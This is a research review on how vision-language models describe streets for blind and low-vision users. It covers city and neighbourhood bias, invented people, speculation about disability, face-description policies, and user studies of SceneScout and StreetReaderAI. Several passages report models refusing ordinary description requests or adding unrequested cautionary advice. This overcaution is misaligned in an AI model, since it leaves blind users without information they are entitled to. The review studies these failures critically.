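Beneduce and colleagues found much the same with personas defined by gender, age and race. GPT-5.1 called 46.5 percent of streets unsafe when told to answer as a woman and 24.5 percent when told to answer as a man. Qwen2.5-VL-72B called 21.6 percent unsafe with the neutral prompt and 44.0 percent with a Black persona. Yet for three of the four models, the ranking of the 56 cities hardly changed between personas. The researchers had no ratings of these images from people in each group, so they couldn't tell whether the personas' answers resembled those people's views or exaggerated them.

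For one test, Zhao and colleagues used ratings by group to pair streets that people of different genders, ages or countries had ranked differently. They then checked whether the models' personas differed in the same way. In 81.7 percent of cases, the model made the same choice for every group. It matched every group's choice in only 2.2 percent of cases, and made the opposite choice for every group in another 2.2 percent.

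Their British persona did little better, moving the models' descriptions only 0.005 to 0.016 closer to the Geograph contributors' and leaving a distance of about 0.52. Regional personas also tended to describe streets in their home regions more positively than the other personas did. This happened in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and region, although the average effect was never larger than 0.16 standard deviations.

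Telling an AI model to speak as a local doesn't give it local knowledge, such as which empty lot the neighbours look after and which one they avoid. It may also make the description harder to question, because a blind visitor could reasonably give more weight to advice that sounds like a resident's.

### Place names

A place's name may be enough to prompt a model to make assumptions about the place, even without a persona prompt. Street-view tools such as StreetReaderAI often include a place name in the prompt.

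In *UrbanFeel*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how city names affect models' judgements by giving 100 street images false city labels. They told each model that the same picture came from Cape Town, Kuala Lumpur, Mexico City, Milan, Paris or Washington, D.C., and asked whether the scene was, for example, beautiful or wealthy. LLaVA-1.6 and DeepSeek-VL2 mostly became more positive when the prompt named a city, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL became less positive. Phi-4's answers hardly changed.

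Labelling a scene with a rich city's name didn't always make the description more favourable. GPT-4o called scenes wealthy much less often when the label was "Paris" or "Milan", sometimes less often than when it was "Cape Town". He and colleagues suggest that an ordinary street looks less wealthy than the streets the model associates with Paris, though they didn't test this explanation. In research by Kim, Li and colleagues on more than 200 cities, adding location information lowered ratings of wealth and beauty for African cities and raised them for Asian and North American ones. The direction of the effect may depend on whether the label fits the picture.

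Neighbourhood names carry their own associations. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tested these without images. The researchers asked seven models to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in each of 186 neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates, or both.

In Chicago, six of the seven models gave nearly the same rating everywhere when they were given only coordinates. When they were given neighbourhood names, the ratings varied much more, and neighbourhoods with more violent crime tended to get lower ones. The models had evidently learned some accurate information about these places. They also gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more Black residents, but in Chicago the share of Black residents correlates so strongly with the crime rate (0.75) that the study couldn't separate the two.

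In Los Angeles, Nguyen and Lin matched 28 pairs of neighbourhoods with similar crime rates but very different shares of Hispanic residents. All seven models rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods as less safe, by an average of 0.18 points for the smallest model and 2.30 for DeepSeek V4. The pairs weren't matched on income, but every model also rated more Hispanic neighbourhoods as less safe in a separate analysis that controlled for both crime and income. Based on that analysis, GPT-4o-mini's rating would be 1.14 points lower for a neighbourhood that is 78 percent Hispanic than for one that is 11 percent Hispanic with the same crime rate and income.

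The researchers then paired neighbourhood names with the wrong city, for example asking GPT-4o-mini about Chicago's Englewood as if it were in Los Angeles. The new ratings correlated with the originals at 0.89, so the model was responding more to the name than to the location. Telling it how each neighbourhood's crime rate compared with the rest of the city didn't remove the demographic penalty either.

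Removing the name eliminates the bias but also the accurate information about crime, so Nguyen and Lin conclude that hiding names does not fix safety ratings. The trade-off looks better for street descriptions, because a neighbourhood's crime rate is irrelevant to describing a curb ramp. An app could leave the name out of the prompt and read it aloud separately from its map data. None of these studies tested whether this would make descriptions fairer.

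### Reading the image or recognising the place

Leaving the name out may not be enough if the model can recognise the place from the picture. In *AI Sees Your Location—But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World*, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested four VLMs on 1,200 images. The models named the correct city up to 53.8 percent of the time and did substantially better in economically developed and densely populated places. Zhao and colleagues told their models not to identify the exact location, but that instruction mainly keeps the location out of the text. Recognising the place may still influence the adjectives a model uses.

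Tan (2026), in *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*, tried to find out whether models rely on a street image or on text about its location. The study gave three small commercial models both, then replaced the image with one from somewhere else and left the text unchanged. If a model relies on the image, its accuracy for the original place should fall.

For building types, accuracy fell by 59 to 67 percentage points, so the models were clearly using the image. For population, two of the three models did about as well with pictures of a different city as long as the prompt still named the original one, so they seem to have relied on the name.

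The results for curb ramps varied by model. The test used 300 street corners in Seattle, half of them with ramps. Swapping in an image of a corner of the opposite kind lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 46.7 points, but lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash by only about 5. With the image alone, GPT-4o-mini classified about 76 percent of the corners correctly, Gemini about 61 percent and Qwen about 53 percent. Qwen therefore did little better than guessing, which would be right 50 percent of the time, but a user could not have told this from the wording of its answers. The city's own register of ramps was right 78 percent of the time.

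Tan also added false records to the prompts. The models usually shifted their answers towards the record, even for features that a photograph can show. GPT-4o-mini followed a false record about road damage for almost every image, and Qwen3.5 Flash did so for 42 percent. A tool that gives its model map data along with a photograph could therefore report a ramp that appears only in an outdated register, and the user would assume it was in the photograph. Identifying the source in the description, for example with "the city's records list a ramp here", would at least let the user judge how far to trust it.

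These tests, which involved objective features, show that text about a place can override the picture. They do not show that recognising a city from its buildings changes the tone of a description. To test that, a researcher would need pictures of similar streets, only some of which the model can recognise.

### Real differences between neighbourhoods

Some differences in how models judge neighbourhoods match real differences between the neighbourhoods. *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* (Howell, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could detect the lasting effects of redlining, the discriminatory lending of the 1930s, in Phoenix. The model listed visible features, such as building condition and the amount of vegetation, in 19,480 Street View images from 1,145 small census areas. It then estimated the share of households in poverty and the amount of tree cover from those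 lists.

According to census data, poverty was 0.64 standard deviations higher in formerly redlined areas than in comparable areas. GPT-4o's estimates gave a difference of 0.58, statistically indistinguishable from the census figure. An older method that counts the pixels belonging to trees, buildings and other objects gave only 0.23. GPT-4o's estimates accounted for 60 percent of the variation in poverty between areas, about twice as much as the older method.

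If a model describes more broken paving and fewer trees in formerly redlined areas, its descriptions may be accurate. Giving the descriptions of every district the same tone would then hide conditions that residents live with, including some that make walking harder.

This is consistent with the compression that Beneduce and colleagues found, because Howell and colleagues converted every measure to standard deviations before comparing them. A model that halved every difference between areas would still have got the same result. They also averaged at least ten images for each area and ran the model five times on each image, whereas a blind user usually gets one description of one view. An estimate of poverty that is accurate on average across a thousand areas can still be wrong about the street in front of the camera, and pedestrians seldom need to know how poor a street is.

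### Bias when residents and outsiders disagree

The meaning of "bias" is clearest in the tests with false labels. If a model calls a street wealthy when the picture is labelled "Mexico City" but not when the same picture is labelled "Milan", nothing in the picture justifies the change. Descriptions of physical features are also fairly simple to judge, because someone can go and check whether a ramp is there.

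People disagree about impressions such as disorder. GPT-4o rated disorder in Detroit well when judged against the national sample's ratings, but very poorly when judged against the residents' ratings. Residents know more about their streets, but they may have stopped noticing things that would trouble a visitor. Neither group can be the standard for every user. A blind person moving to Detroit may want the residents' view, while someone changing buses there for the first time may care more about what a newcomer would notice.

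Ratings of streets differ between locals and outsiders, but Quintana and Gu, in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, found that they also varied with demographic group and personality. *Explaining urban street perception inequities between residents and tourists*, which covers a historic district of Xi'an, adds that changes in light and weather, which a single street-view image can't capture, may affect the gap between residents' and tourists' ratings. None of these studies compares a model with BLV residents as a group, although someone who judges a street by its traffic noise and its surface may rate it quite differently from a sighted neighbour.

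A description can avoid some of this dispute by giving the evidence instead of a judgement. "Two houses have boarded windows, and the sidewalk is clear" lets readers judge the street for themselves, unlike "a run-down area". But a model could still produce biased descriptions from true statements if it mentioned boarded windows in one district and flower boxes in another when both districts have both. Finding that kind of bias requires comparing how often the model mentions each feature across matched photographs from each district.

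## How people in street scenes are described

Street photographs often include passers-by, and a model can make unsupported judgements about them, as it can about buildings. It can also invent people, or leave out what someone looks like because its developer trained it not to describe faces. Nearly all the research on these problems uses other kinds of images, such as computer-generated pictures of people at work or snapshots posted on social media, so it is weaker evidence about streets than the tests of sidewalks and hazards.

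### People who are not there

A blind pedestrian at a crossing may want to know if someone else is waiting there, because that person could help or may already have pressed the button. But Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026) found in *Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias* that models often mention people in pictures that show none. Twenty-two open models captioned 664 such pictures, and 48.8 percent of their captions mentioned a person, compared with 12.5 percent of human captions of the same pictures. Three of the newest commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, each mentioned a person in more than half of their captions. OpenAI's models made this error more often with each generation tested, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

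The pictures were general scenes, but one showed a child's tricycle beside a crosswalk. A human caption mentioned only the tricycle and the crosswalk. Qwen3-VL-8B's description included the sentence "A child is likely waiting at a pedestrian crossing signal" and suggested that the child might have pressed the button. A blind reader who believed this might not look for the button.

The 48.8 percent figure overstates how often the models hallucinated, because it includes phrases such as "ready for guests", which don't mean that anyone is present. Averaged across the 22 models, about 34 percent of captions described someone as present, compared with 6.5 percent of human-written captions. The prompt also included a request for a "best guess of what might be happening", which encourages storytelling. An app that prompts a model only for visible features might produce fewer invented people, although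 human writers given the study's prompt seldom invented anyone.

The rate also varies widely with the type of picture. On average, the models mentioned a person in 73 percent of the scenes with tools but 23 percent of those with animals. In another collection, which has many close-ups of single objects, eight of the models mentioned people in about 12 percent of their captions. Madinei and colleagues give no separate rate for street scenes, where a model might mention a rider when the picture shows only a parked bicycle.

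Telling a model not to mention people unless they are visible helps only a little. This instruction lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate of mentioning absent people from 64.8 to 45.2 percent. Extra training worked much better, lowering the average rate across all 22 models to about 10 percent. To make the training data, the team had eight models caption pictures without people. Whenever a caption mentioned someone, the same model wrote a second version without people, then judged which of the two was better, once with each caption first. The team kept the pairs in which the model chose the version without people both times, and added examples from pictures that did show people.

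A model could avoid inventing people in pictures without any by never mentioning people at all, much as a captioner can improve its CHAIR score by naming fewer objects. Madinei and colleagues guarded against this by scoring pictures with and without people separately. Each caption's score was the share of human captions for the same picture that agreed with it on whether to mention a person. A model that never mentioned people would score 87.5 percent on pictures without people but 6.9 percent on pictures with them. Training raised the models' average on pictures without people from 55.3 to 84.7 percent and left their average on the others almost unchanged, though they mentioned visible people 1.2 percentage points less often. Before using such a model in a street app, a developer should check whether the people it leaves out include any that a pedestrian could walk into.

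### Adding a disability to the prompt

The wording of a request can change what a model infers about a person in a picture. In their January 2026 audit, Panda and colleagues had 15 models describe 200 computer-generated pictures of people at work and in everyday activities. For each picture, the models received one neutral request and nine that said the person "may have" a type of disability, such as a vision impairment or a mental health disorder. A judge model compared each of the nine resulting descriptions with the neutral one, checking for speculation about the person's abilities, feelings or limitations, and for deficit language such as "suffers from" or "confined to".

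The team then repeated the nine requests with an added instruction to be "factual and neutral" and to avoid assumptions, stereotypes and character judgements. The table gives the percentage of descriptions with each fault for seven of the models.

| Model | Speculation | Speculation, neutral wording | Deficit language | Deficit language, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
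| Grok 4 | 36.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Aya Vision 8B (open version) | 75.3 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| Pixtral 12B | 76.3 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3 | 31.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Speculation was common, appearing in a median of 41 percent of descriptions across the 15 models. In one published example, a model attributed a speech impediment to a man because of his "slurred speech", which a still picture cannot convey. Another suggested that a woman sweeping a floor might have obsessive-compulsive disorder. Deficit language was much rarer, appearing in fewer than 5 percent of descriptions from each of 11 models.

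The neutral wording reduced speculation in all 15 models and brought the median down to about 4 percent. A developer could easily add such an instruction to an app, though the result for Gemma 3 4B shows that it may not be enough for a small model.

The neutral wording also reduced refusals to about zero in every model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, refused some or all of the request in about 35 percent of cases when the prompt mentioned a disability, but almost never with the neutral wording. GPT-4o's rate went from about 42 to 41 percent. The published rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 22 to 41 percent, but the second figure may be a copying error, because the model's results with the neutral wording are nearly identical to GPT-4o's on every measure. A refusal avoids speculation but gives a blind reader no information about the person.

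The audit's prompt mentioned the disability, so the results can't show what models write unprompted about, for example, a man with a white cane on a street corner. Panda and colleagues leave pictures with visible signs of disability, such as assistive devices, to future research. StreetReaderAI's prompt can also mention a disability, but it is the user's and not that of anyone in the photograph. The audit didn't test whether mentioning the user's disability would make a model speculate about passers-by.

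People with disabilities gave feedback on the design of the audit, and its abstract says that annotators "with lived experience of disability" validated the judge model. The appendix describes two annotators, a sighted specialist in language processing and someone who had worked with accessibility technologies, but doesn't state whether the second is disabled. They checked 120 descriptions from five open models, all written in response to prompts about vision impairment. The judge's assessments of speculation matched theirs 90 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the judge applied the written rules much as they did, at least for vision impairment, but it doesn't show that disabled people would find the neutral descriptions respectful or useful.

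### Gender and race

Researchers studied gender and racial bias long before they studied disability bias. Panda and colleagues review work in which models associated jobs and activities with particular genders, and in which the tone and detail of descriptions varied with a person's apparent gender and race. Fraser and Kiritchenko reported such differences in tone and detail in 2024, and the audit reused their pictures. Each set of pictures shows nearly the same scene but varies the person's apparent gender and race, so the setting is unlikely to explain differences between the descriptions.

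In the 2026 audit, the models' descriptions contained more speculation about men than about women, and more about white people than about Black people. Descriptions of white men were the most speculative, and those of Black women kept most closely to visible details. The difference by race was larger and more consistent than the difference by gender. Descriptions of women, particularly Black women, contained slightly more stereotyped or deficit language.

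It is unclear who is worse off, because the audit didn't measure omissions. Descriptions of white men contained more unsupported claims, but a more literal description is better only if it is also complete. The comparison also covers only descriptions written after the prompt mentioned a disability, so the pattern may differ for an ordinary request to describe a street.

### Whether to describe appearance

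Even a model with no such biases would have to either mention or omit a stranger's race, gender or disability. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) examines this conflict in automatic image descriptions, including Facebook's. Blind people need descriptions to get information that sighted people already have, but sorting people by race or gender treats identity as something a camera can detect.

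In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 people who use screen readers (software that reads a screen aloud). All were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, so they could speak both as readers of descriptions and as people who are often described wrongly. Nineteen knew that others had misrepresented them, mostly by getting their race or gender wrong, and 13 of those said it had significantly harmed them. Those 13 included nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants and four of the 17 participants of colour.

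Even so, participants generally wanted to know more about other people's appearance than descriptions gave them. Nineteen wanted this information when a conversation was about identity. About half wanted it to "read a room", for instance to judge how openly they could talk about race or to find people like themselves. One participant learned that a colleague was Black only when the colleague mentioned it while talking about unequal pay, and regretted missing the conversations they could have had earlier.

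Leaving out a person's appearance isn't neutral either. Several participants thought that people assume a person is white, cisgender (not transgender) and non-disabled unless told otherwise. Others worried that mentioning race or gender in every description would give these traits more weight than a sighted person would give them at a glance.

Bennett and colleagues recruited mainly through activist groups and asked mostly about social media, where people, unlike passers-by in a street photograph, can write their own descriptions or correct someone else's. Describing visible features avoids some of the guessing. When describing their own photographs, 17 participants regularly mentioned features such as white canes and guide dogs, while only three regularly gave their race, gender and disabilities. A street description such as "A person with a white cane is waiting on the left" likewise reports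 what is visible and leaves the inference to the reader.

This doesn't settle which features to mention. A model that gave skin colour only for Black people would be biased even if every statement were true. One participant pointed out that skin tone doesn't always match racial identity. When a description has only two or three sentences to cover a whole crossing, a pedestrian will usually need to know where people are and which way they are moving more than what they look like.

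### Omission by policy

Developers have also set rules for how their systems describe people. According to Bennett and colleagues, Seeing AI told users the apparent age and gender of people in photographs in 2021. OpenAI set stricter rules for GPT-4V, the model behind Be My AI, which blind and low-vision people began testing in March 2023.

Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester, had been using the Be My Eyes app when it stopped describing faces and told him they had been obscured for privacy reasons. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reported that he felt he should have the same information as a sighted person. David Redmond described heated arguments in Facebook groups, where some users blamed Be My Eyes for the change.

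Be My Eyes responded on September 18, 2023, in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*. It explained that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave out descriptions of them, and agreed with users that this was frustrating. It distinguished describing a face, which users wanted, from identifying a person, which raises difficult legal questions. Without descriptions of faces, users could not check their own appearance or fully enjoy family photographs.

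A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) set out rules requiring the model to refuse to identify people, state sensitive traits such as age or race, or draw conclusions about a person that the picture didn't support. In internal tests, the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify someone and all requests for unsupported conclusions. By contrast, when testers asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture, it focused on her body weight.

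But such a rule can block useful answers. OpenAI gives "what job does she have?" as an example of a question that a picture typically can't answer. On a street, a uniform sometimes shows a person's job, and a blind pedestrian might want to know that the person at the crossing is a police officer directing traffic. OpenAI called its refusals a "conservative approach" and hoped to relax them in low-risk situations.

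OpenAI also planned an exception for Be My Eyes that would let the app describe faces without naming anyone. OpenAI left open whether such rules should generally give visually impaired people special consideration. The app has since described at least some faces. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* summarises an account by Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist who used the app while applying skin-care products. Her experience doesn't show what the app will now say about a stranger's age or race.

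A better camera or a more capable model won't restore details that a rule excludes. Users can take the rule into account if they know about it. Mosen knew because the app gave privacy as the reason, but when a description leaves out a face without saying so, the reader can't tell whether a rule excluded it or the model failed to detect it.

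## Studies of street-view prototypes with blind participants

Many tests of street descriptions involve no users, but two studies of street-view tools included blind participants. *SceneScout* (Jain, Findlater and Gleason, 2025) tested a prototype from Apple and Columbia University with ten people. *StreetReaderAI* (Froehlich, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's prototype with eleven. SceneScout describes every stretch of a route, while StreetReaderAI gives most of its information in answer to questions.

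### How SceneScout describes a route

SceneScout combines OpenAI's GPT-4o with Apple's map data and street-level photographs. In its first mode, Route Preview, the user enters a start and a destination. The software plans a walking route and fetches new photographs every 30 to 40 metres along it. GPT-4o receives photographs covering the 180 degrees ahead, or the full 360 degrees at junctions. The prompt also includes the names and distances of nearby places, and usually the previous description. GPT-4o then writes a short, a medium and a long description of each stretch. For the destination, it writes a more detailed description of the path, the sidewalk, useful landmarks and any signs.

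The second mode, Virtual Exploration, has no fixed route. The user types what they are looking for, such as a quiet residential area with parks, and adds keywords such as "schools". SceneScout tailors its block-by-block street descriptions to both. At each junction it describes what lies in every direction and recommends one, but the user chooses which way to go.

For junctions in Route Preview, the prompt tells GPT-4o to always report whether there are audible signals and tactile paving, along with the sidewalk's width and any obstacles. This checklist should stop the model from using up its few sentences on shops, but it doesn't always work. In one example from the paper, the medium-length description of a junction leaves out the audible signals that the short and long ones mention. The long description also places a shop 59 metres to the left, while the short one places it 59 metres north,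 which is straight ahead for someone following the route.

The checklist could also encourage hallucinations. The same prompt contains a sample answer in which the junction has accessible signals and tactile paving on all four sides. A photograph often doesn't show whether a signal makes a sound, so a model that has to mention signals might copy the sample. Jain and colleagues didn't test this, but the errors they found included false pedestrian signals.

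Another instruction tells the model not to repeat what the previous description covered. This saves listening time, but it makes an omission harder to interpret. If a description doesn't mention tactile paving, the paving may be the same as before, or it may have ended and the model missed the change.

### Ratings of usefulness and trust

All ten participants used screen readers and worked at a large American technology company, six of them as software engineers. Nine were totally blind and one had low vision. In remote sessions of 90 to 120 minutes, they tried each mode in one place they knew and one they didn't, then rated the mode from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

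| | Route Preview | Virtual Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of descriptions | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Usefulness | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Trust | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Confidence about what to expect | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Likely to use in familiar places | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Likely to use in unfamiliar places | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Participants found the descriptions more useful than trustworthy, which is sensible since the tool makes mistakes. One said he wouldn't trust a reported pedestrian signal until he had touched it. With only ten participants, the small differences between the two modes could be due to chance.

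Participants valued some details that a list of accessibility features might not include. One valued knowing whether a bus shelter is transparent, because a blind passenger can then stay out of the rain and still be seen by the driver. Another learned from a sign restricting a street to authorised vehicles that a hired car couldn't pick her up there. A third learned that the fence along a familiar sidewalk was wrought iron. One participant said that sighted people may not think to describe such details, and that "a blind person might not know how to ask."

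### What participants objected to

Participants wanted to know where things were, especially when previewing a route. One explained that it isn't enough to report that a corner has curb cuts (curb ramps), because some corners in his city have two at 90 degrees to each other and others have a single one at 45 degrees. With two, each ramp usually points along one of the crossings. A single diagonal ramp can point towards the middle of the junction, so a blind person who lines up with it may walk into traffic. "There are curb ramps at all corners" is true of both layouts but omits which way the ramps point.

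Participants also objected to advice. SceneScout told one participant that the sidewalks were wide "but caution is advised" because of obstructions such as parked vehicles. She responded, "Tell me the information." A sentence such as "parked vehicles block part of the sidewalk" would have kept the useful fact without the advice. Another participant warned against assuming how a person will cross, since one user might check the signal with a different app and another might call a friend by video. Participants advised against describing tactile paving as being for blind people.

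The phrase "quiet residential area" drew a similar complaint. One participant asked how the system could know that the area was quiet and thought it was "making that up". He worried that such a description could give someone false expectations of a neighbourhood. The word "quiet" may well have come from users, because Virtual Exploration puts the user's intention into the prompt. If someone asks for a quiet area, the model is more likely to treat trees and houses in a photograph as evidence of quiet. In the paper's example, a fictional user looking for a quiet neighbourhood gets a recommendation based on parked cars, tidy sidewalks and trees, "indicating a quieter residential area".

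Vague terms caused trouble too. One participant wanted "landscaped area" replaced with "grass", "dirt" or "park", whichever it was.

The last major objection was to the camera's position. A camera on a car took the photographs from the road, so something on the left in the picture may not be on the left of a person on the sidewalk. Sighted people can easily adjust for this because they see the road and the sidewalk in the picture. A blind user has to work it out from the description, and one participant said the software should do it instead.

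### What the grading of 550 sentences left out

To measure accuracy, the team took a random fifth of the descriptions from the participants' sessions, 126 in all, and graded more than 550 sentences. Two researchers graded a small subset together, and one of them did the rest, comparing each sentence with the photographs and map data behind it. They found 72 percent of the sentences correct, 14 percent partly correct and 8 percent wrong. They could not check the other 6 percent from the pictures.

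More than half the errors were hallucinations. Plausible details that weren't there, such as pedestrian signals at a crossing without any, made up 40 percent of all errors, and whole objects that didn't exist made up 16 percent. Another 19 percent were factual errors such as misread text, and 16 percent were errors of position such as "left" for "right".

A published summary of the revised version, Jain, Findlater and Gleason's *SceneScout* (2026), repeats the ratings for relevance and usefulness and the figures of 72 percent correct and 8 percent wrong. It describes the errors as evenly split among four kinds, which doesn't match the 2025 percentages. The 2025 breakdown is more detailed, but the 40 percent figure is less certain than the others.

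An error rate per sentence understates how often a user will hear an error. Long descriptions averaged about eight sentences. If 22 percent of sentences contain an error and the errors occur independently, the chance that an eight-sentence description contains at least one is

1 − 0.78⁸ = 0.86

The chance that at least one of eight sentences is completely wrong is 1 − 0.92⁸, or 49 percent. Errors probably cluster in difficult scenes, which would lower both figures, but a user who reads the long descriptions of a whole route will almost certainly encounter several. Short descriptions don't solve the problem, because in Route Preview their sentences contained more facts and had errors more often.

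The team graded only the sentences GPT-4o had written, so it could not count omissions. It could have marked every sentence correct in the medium description that left out the audible signals. The team also rated how well the Virtual Exploration descriptions matched the user's intention, and judged 61 percent fully relevant, 35 percent partly relevant and 4 percent not relevant. These ratings don't count omissions either, since a relevant description can still leave out the most important thing in the picture.

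The grading does support the complaint about unsupported judgements. A quarter of the sentences mixed visible facts with subjective words such as "busy", "well-maintained" or "quiet". These words were much more common in Virtual Exploration, mainly in sentences meant to address the user's intention. Participants still rated that mode's descriptions as more relevant, so they may accept subjective words when learning what a neighbourhood is like but object to them when planning a walk.

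Jain and colleagues also report that 95 percent of sentences described things likely to last, which matters because street-view images can be years old. That figure includes both the 79 percent of sentences that were likely to remain true and the 16 percent that might not, often because they described how busy a place was.

### How StreetReaderAI works

Two of the five people who designed StreetReaderAI are blind, and they tried successive versions in nine sessions. Early versions described every new view automatically. The designers dropped this because it produced too much speech, so the user now has to ask for a description.

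The user moves through Google Street View with the arrow keys. Left and right turn the view by 45 degrees, and up and down move one photograph forwards or back, usually 5 to 15 metres. Another key jumps to the next junction or 70 metres ahead, whichever comes first. After each turn or step, the software reads out map data such as the heading, address or nearby places. To find out what the photograph shows, the user can press a key for a short description or talk to a chat assistant that retains the earlier views. Both use Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

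Froehlich and colleagues recruited their eleven participants mainly through local organisations and mailing lists, and tested the prototype in person. They describe every participant as blind, but their table lists two with low vision and four more who could detect some light. All eleven used white canes.

After a practice visit to a café, participants explored a bus stop, a playground and a Mexican restaurant. Then they had to find an ice cream shop in Minneapolis and a Japanese restaurant in Paris. All ten who attempted the ice cream shop task found the shop, taking an average of 13.8 minutes for a 107-metre route. They spent much of that time getting oriented, with an average of 28 turns and 17 requests to the AI. All seven who had time for the Paris task finished it.

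Participants rated the tool's usefulness at 6.4 out of 7. Most said that without it they would rely on other people for this kind of information, and one said they wouldn't get it.

### What participants asked

Participants used the chat 917 times and asked for a description only 136 times. The researchers gave each chat message up to three labels, so the percentages in the table can add up to more than 100%.

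| Type of message | Share of 917 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position or direction | 27.0% | How far away is the bus stop? |
| Whether something exists | 26.5% | Is there a bench? |
| Request for a description | 18.4% | What is in front of me? |
| Location of an object or place | 14.9% | Where is the entrance? |
| Follow-up | 14.4% | Tell me more about the mural |
| Clarification or confirmation | 6.4% | So there is no bike rack? |
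| Safety or accessibility | 5.6% | Is there a marked crosswalk? |

The large share of questions about position matches the SceneScout participants' complaint about spatial precision. StreetReaderAI let people ask follow-up questions. One participant asked where a café's door was and was told it was directly in front of him. This was wrong, but the assistant corrected it only after he said he had thought the junction was in front of him. It then agreed that the junction was straight ahead and put the door slightly to the left.

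The figures overstate how much participants preferred the chat. A single conversation could include many messages, and 73 of the 917 messages contained thanks or other pleasantries. No participant knew the Mac keyboard, so speaking was easier than pressing keys. One said that with a more familiar keyboard he would have started with a description and then asked questions. Most participants did start with a description when they arrived at a place, so descriptions still influenced what they asked about.

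Only 51 messages, fewer than five per participant, concerned safety or accessibility. Froehlich and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of questions reflects the tasks. Participants had little reason to worry about traffic in a laboratory exercise involving a playground and a restaurant, and people might ask about safety and accessibility far more often when preparing to walk somewhere.

### Answers that denied what was there

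The researchers graded the answers to 816 questions, although their counts add up to 815. The chat assistant answered 703 correctly (86.3 percent), 26 partly correctly (3.2 percent) and 32 wrongly (3.9 percent). It gave no answer to the other 54 (6.6 percent), mostly because it lacked information such as bus timetables or restaurant menus. These results can't be compared directly with SceneScout's, which look worse, because the tools used different models and a yes-or-no answer about a bench can be wrong in fewer ways than a sentence describing a junction. In both studies, members of the team that built the tool graded its output.

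In 20 of the 32 wrong answers, the assistant denied that something existed when it did. The most common case was a bike rack outside the Mexican restaurant. The assistant told some participants it was there and others that it wasn't. A false denial is worse than an omission because users still have a reason to ask about something a description doesn't mention, but most people would stop asking after a clear "no".

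A user can't judge from the overall accuracy of 86 percent how far to trust a "no", because the researchers don't report how many times the assistant said something wasn't there. One in five of these answers would be false if there were 100 in total, and one in ten if there were 200. Either would be a serious error rate for someone asking whether a route has steps.

Participants had few ways to detect these errors. They rated the accuracy of the information at 5.7 out of 7 for exploring places and 5.5 for finding routes, but one added, "I don't have vision so I don't really know." One participant caught a mistake when the assistant told him there was no Mexican restaurant nearby, but the map messages read out the restaurant's name as he turned. The map didn't depend on the model's reading of the picture, but most bike racks, benches and low branches have no such second source of information.

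Participants could also check the tools against places they knew. When one participant visited a fast-food restaurant he knew, he realised at once that the tool had taken him to the wrong branch. Participants in the SceneScout study judged its reliability partly by how well it described familiar streets. This can make a tool seem more reliable than it is, because a user who knows the main shops on a street may not know whether every corner has tactile paving.

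### Whether questions can recover omissions

For a question to recover something that a description left out, the user has to ask about it and the model has to answer correctly:

share recovered = share asked about × share answered correctly when asked

StreetReaderAI's study mainly provides evidence about the second factor. After participants explored each place, the researchers asked them set questions, 20 in all, and encouraged them to use the tool if they didn't know an answer. Participants got 93 percent right, and every mistake came from the AI. In the restaurant scenario, a friend wanted to know about a bike rack, so both the scenario and a set question prompted participants to ask about it. Their average score on that question was still only 64 percent.

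Without those prompts, fewer would have asked. If half of all users thought to ask about the bike rack, and the model answered as it did in the study, about 32 percent would learn it was there (0.5 × 0.64). A person meeting a friend who cycles might well ask. Far fewer would learn of something unexpected, such as a scooter across a ramp or a branch at head height, because nothing in the conversation would prompt them to ask about it.

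The preference for chat is therefore good evidence that people want control over what they hear, but it isn't evidence that descriptions can safely be shorter. Descriptions can tell users about things they would never have asked about. SceneScout's participants said this was true of the wrought-iron fence and the transparent bus shelter, and one of StreetReaderAI's blind designers described exploration as partly "serendipity". If developers rely on users' questions to fill the gaps, people unfamiliar with a street will get less information than those who know it, because they have less idea what to ask.

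One button in StreetReaderAI produces a description that lists mobility features, possible obstacles and safety risks, followed by three suggested questions. These could prompt a user to ask about a crossing's signal. But the suggestions come from the same model and the same image as the description, so they are unlikely to mention an obstacle the model has failed to detect. A fixed checklist wouldn't depend on what the model had detected, though the answers would still need checking, as SceneScout's false signals show.

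Participants disagreed about what a fuller description should contain. Some StreetReaderAI users found car colours and passers-by distracting, while others thought such details might show how busy a street was. One SceneScout user was delighted to hear about a purple umbrella because it gave her a landmark to share with a sighted friend. SceneScout's participants wanted the system to learn their preferences over several sessions. That would reduce unwanted detail, but a system that learned to omit parked vehicles could also omit one that was blocking the sidewalk.

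### No one walked the routes

No participant in either study walked a described route afterwards. The studies show that people can answer questions about a place after exploring it on a computer, and that they expect this to help them. The studies don't show whether participants would find the entrance, line up correctly at the crossing or avoid the roadworks. A missing detail that seems unimportant at a desk can be crucial on the street, though a cane might make up for many omissions.

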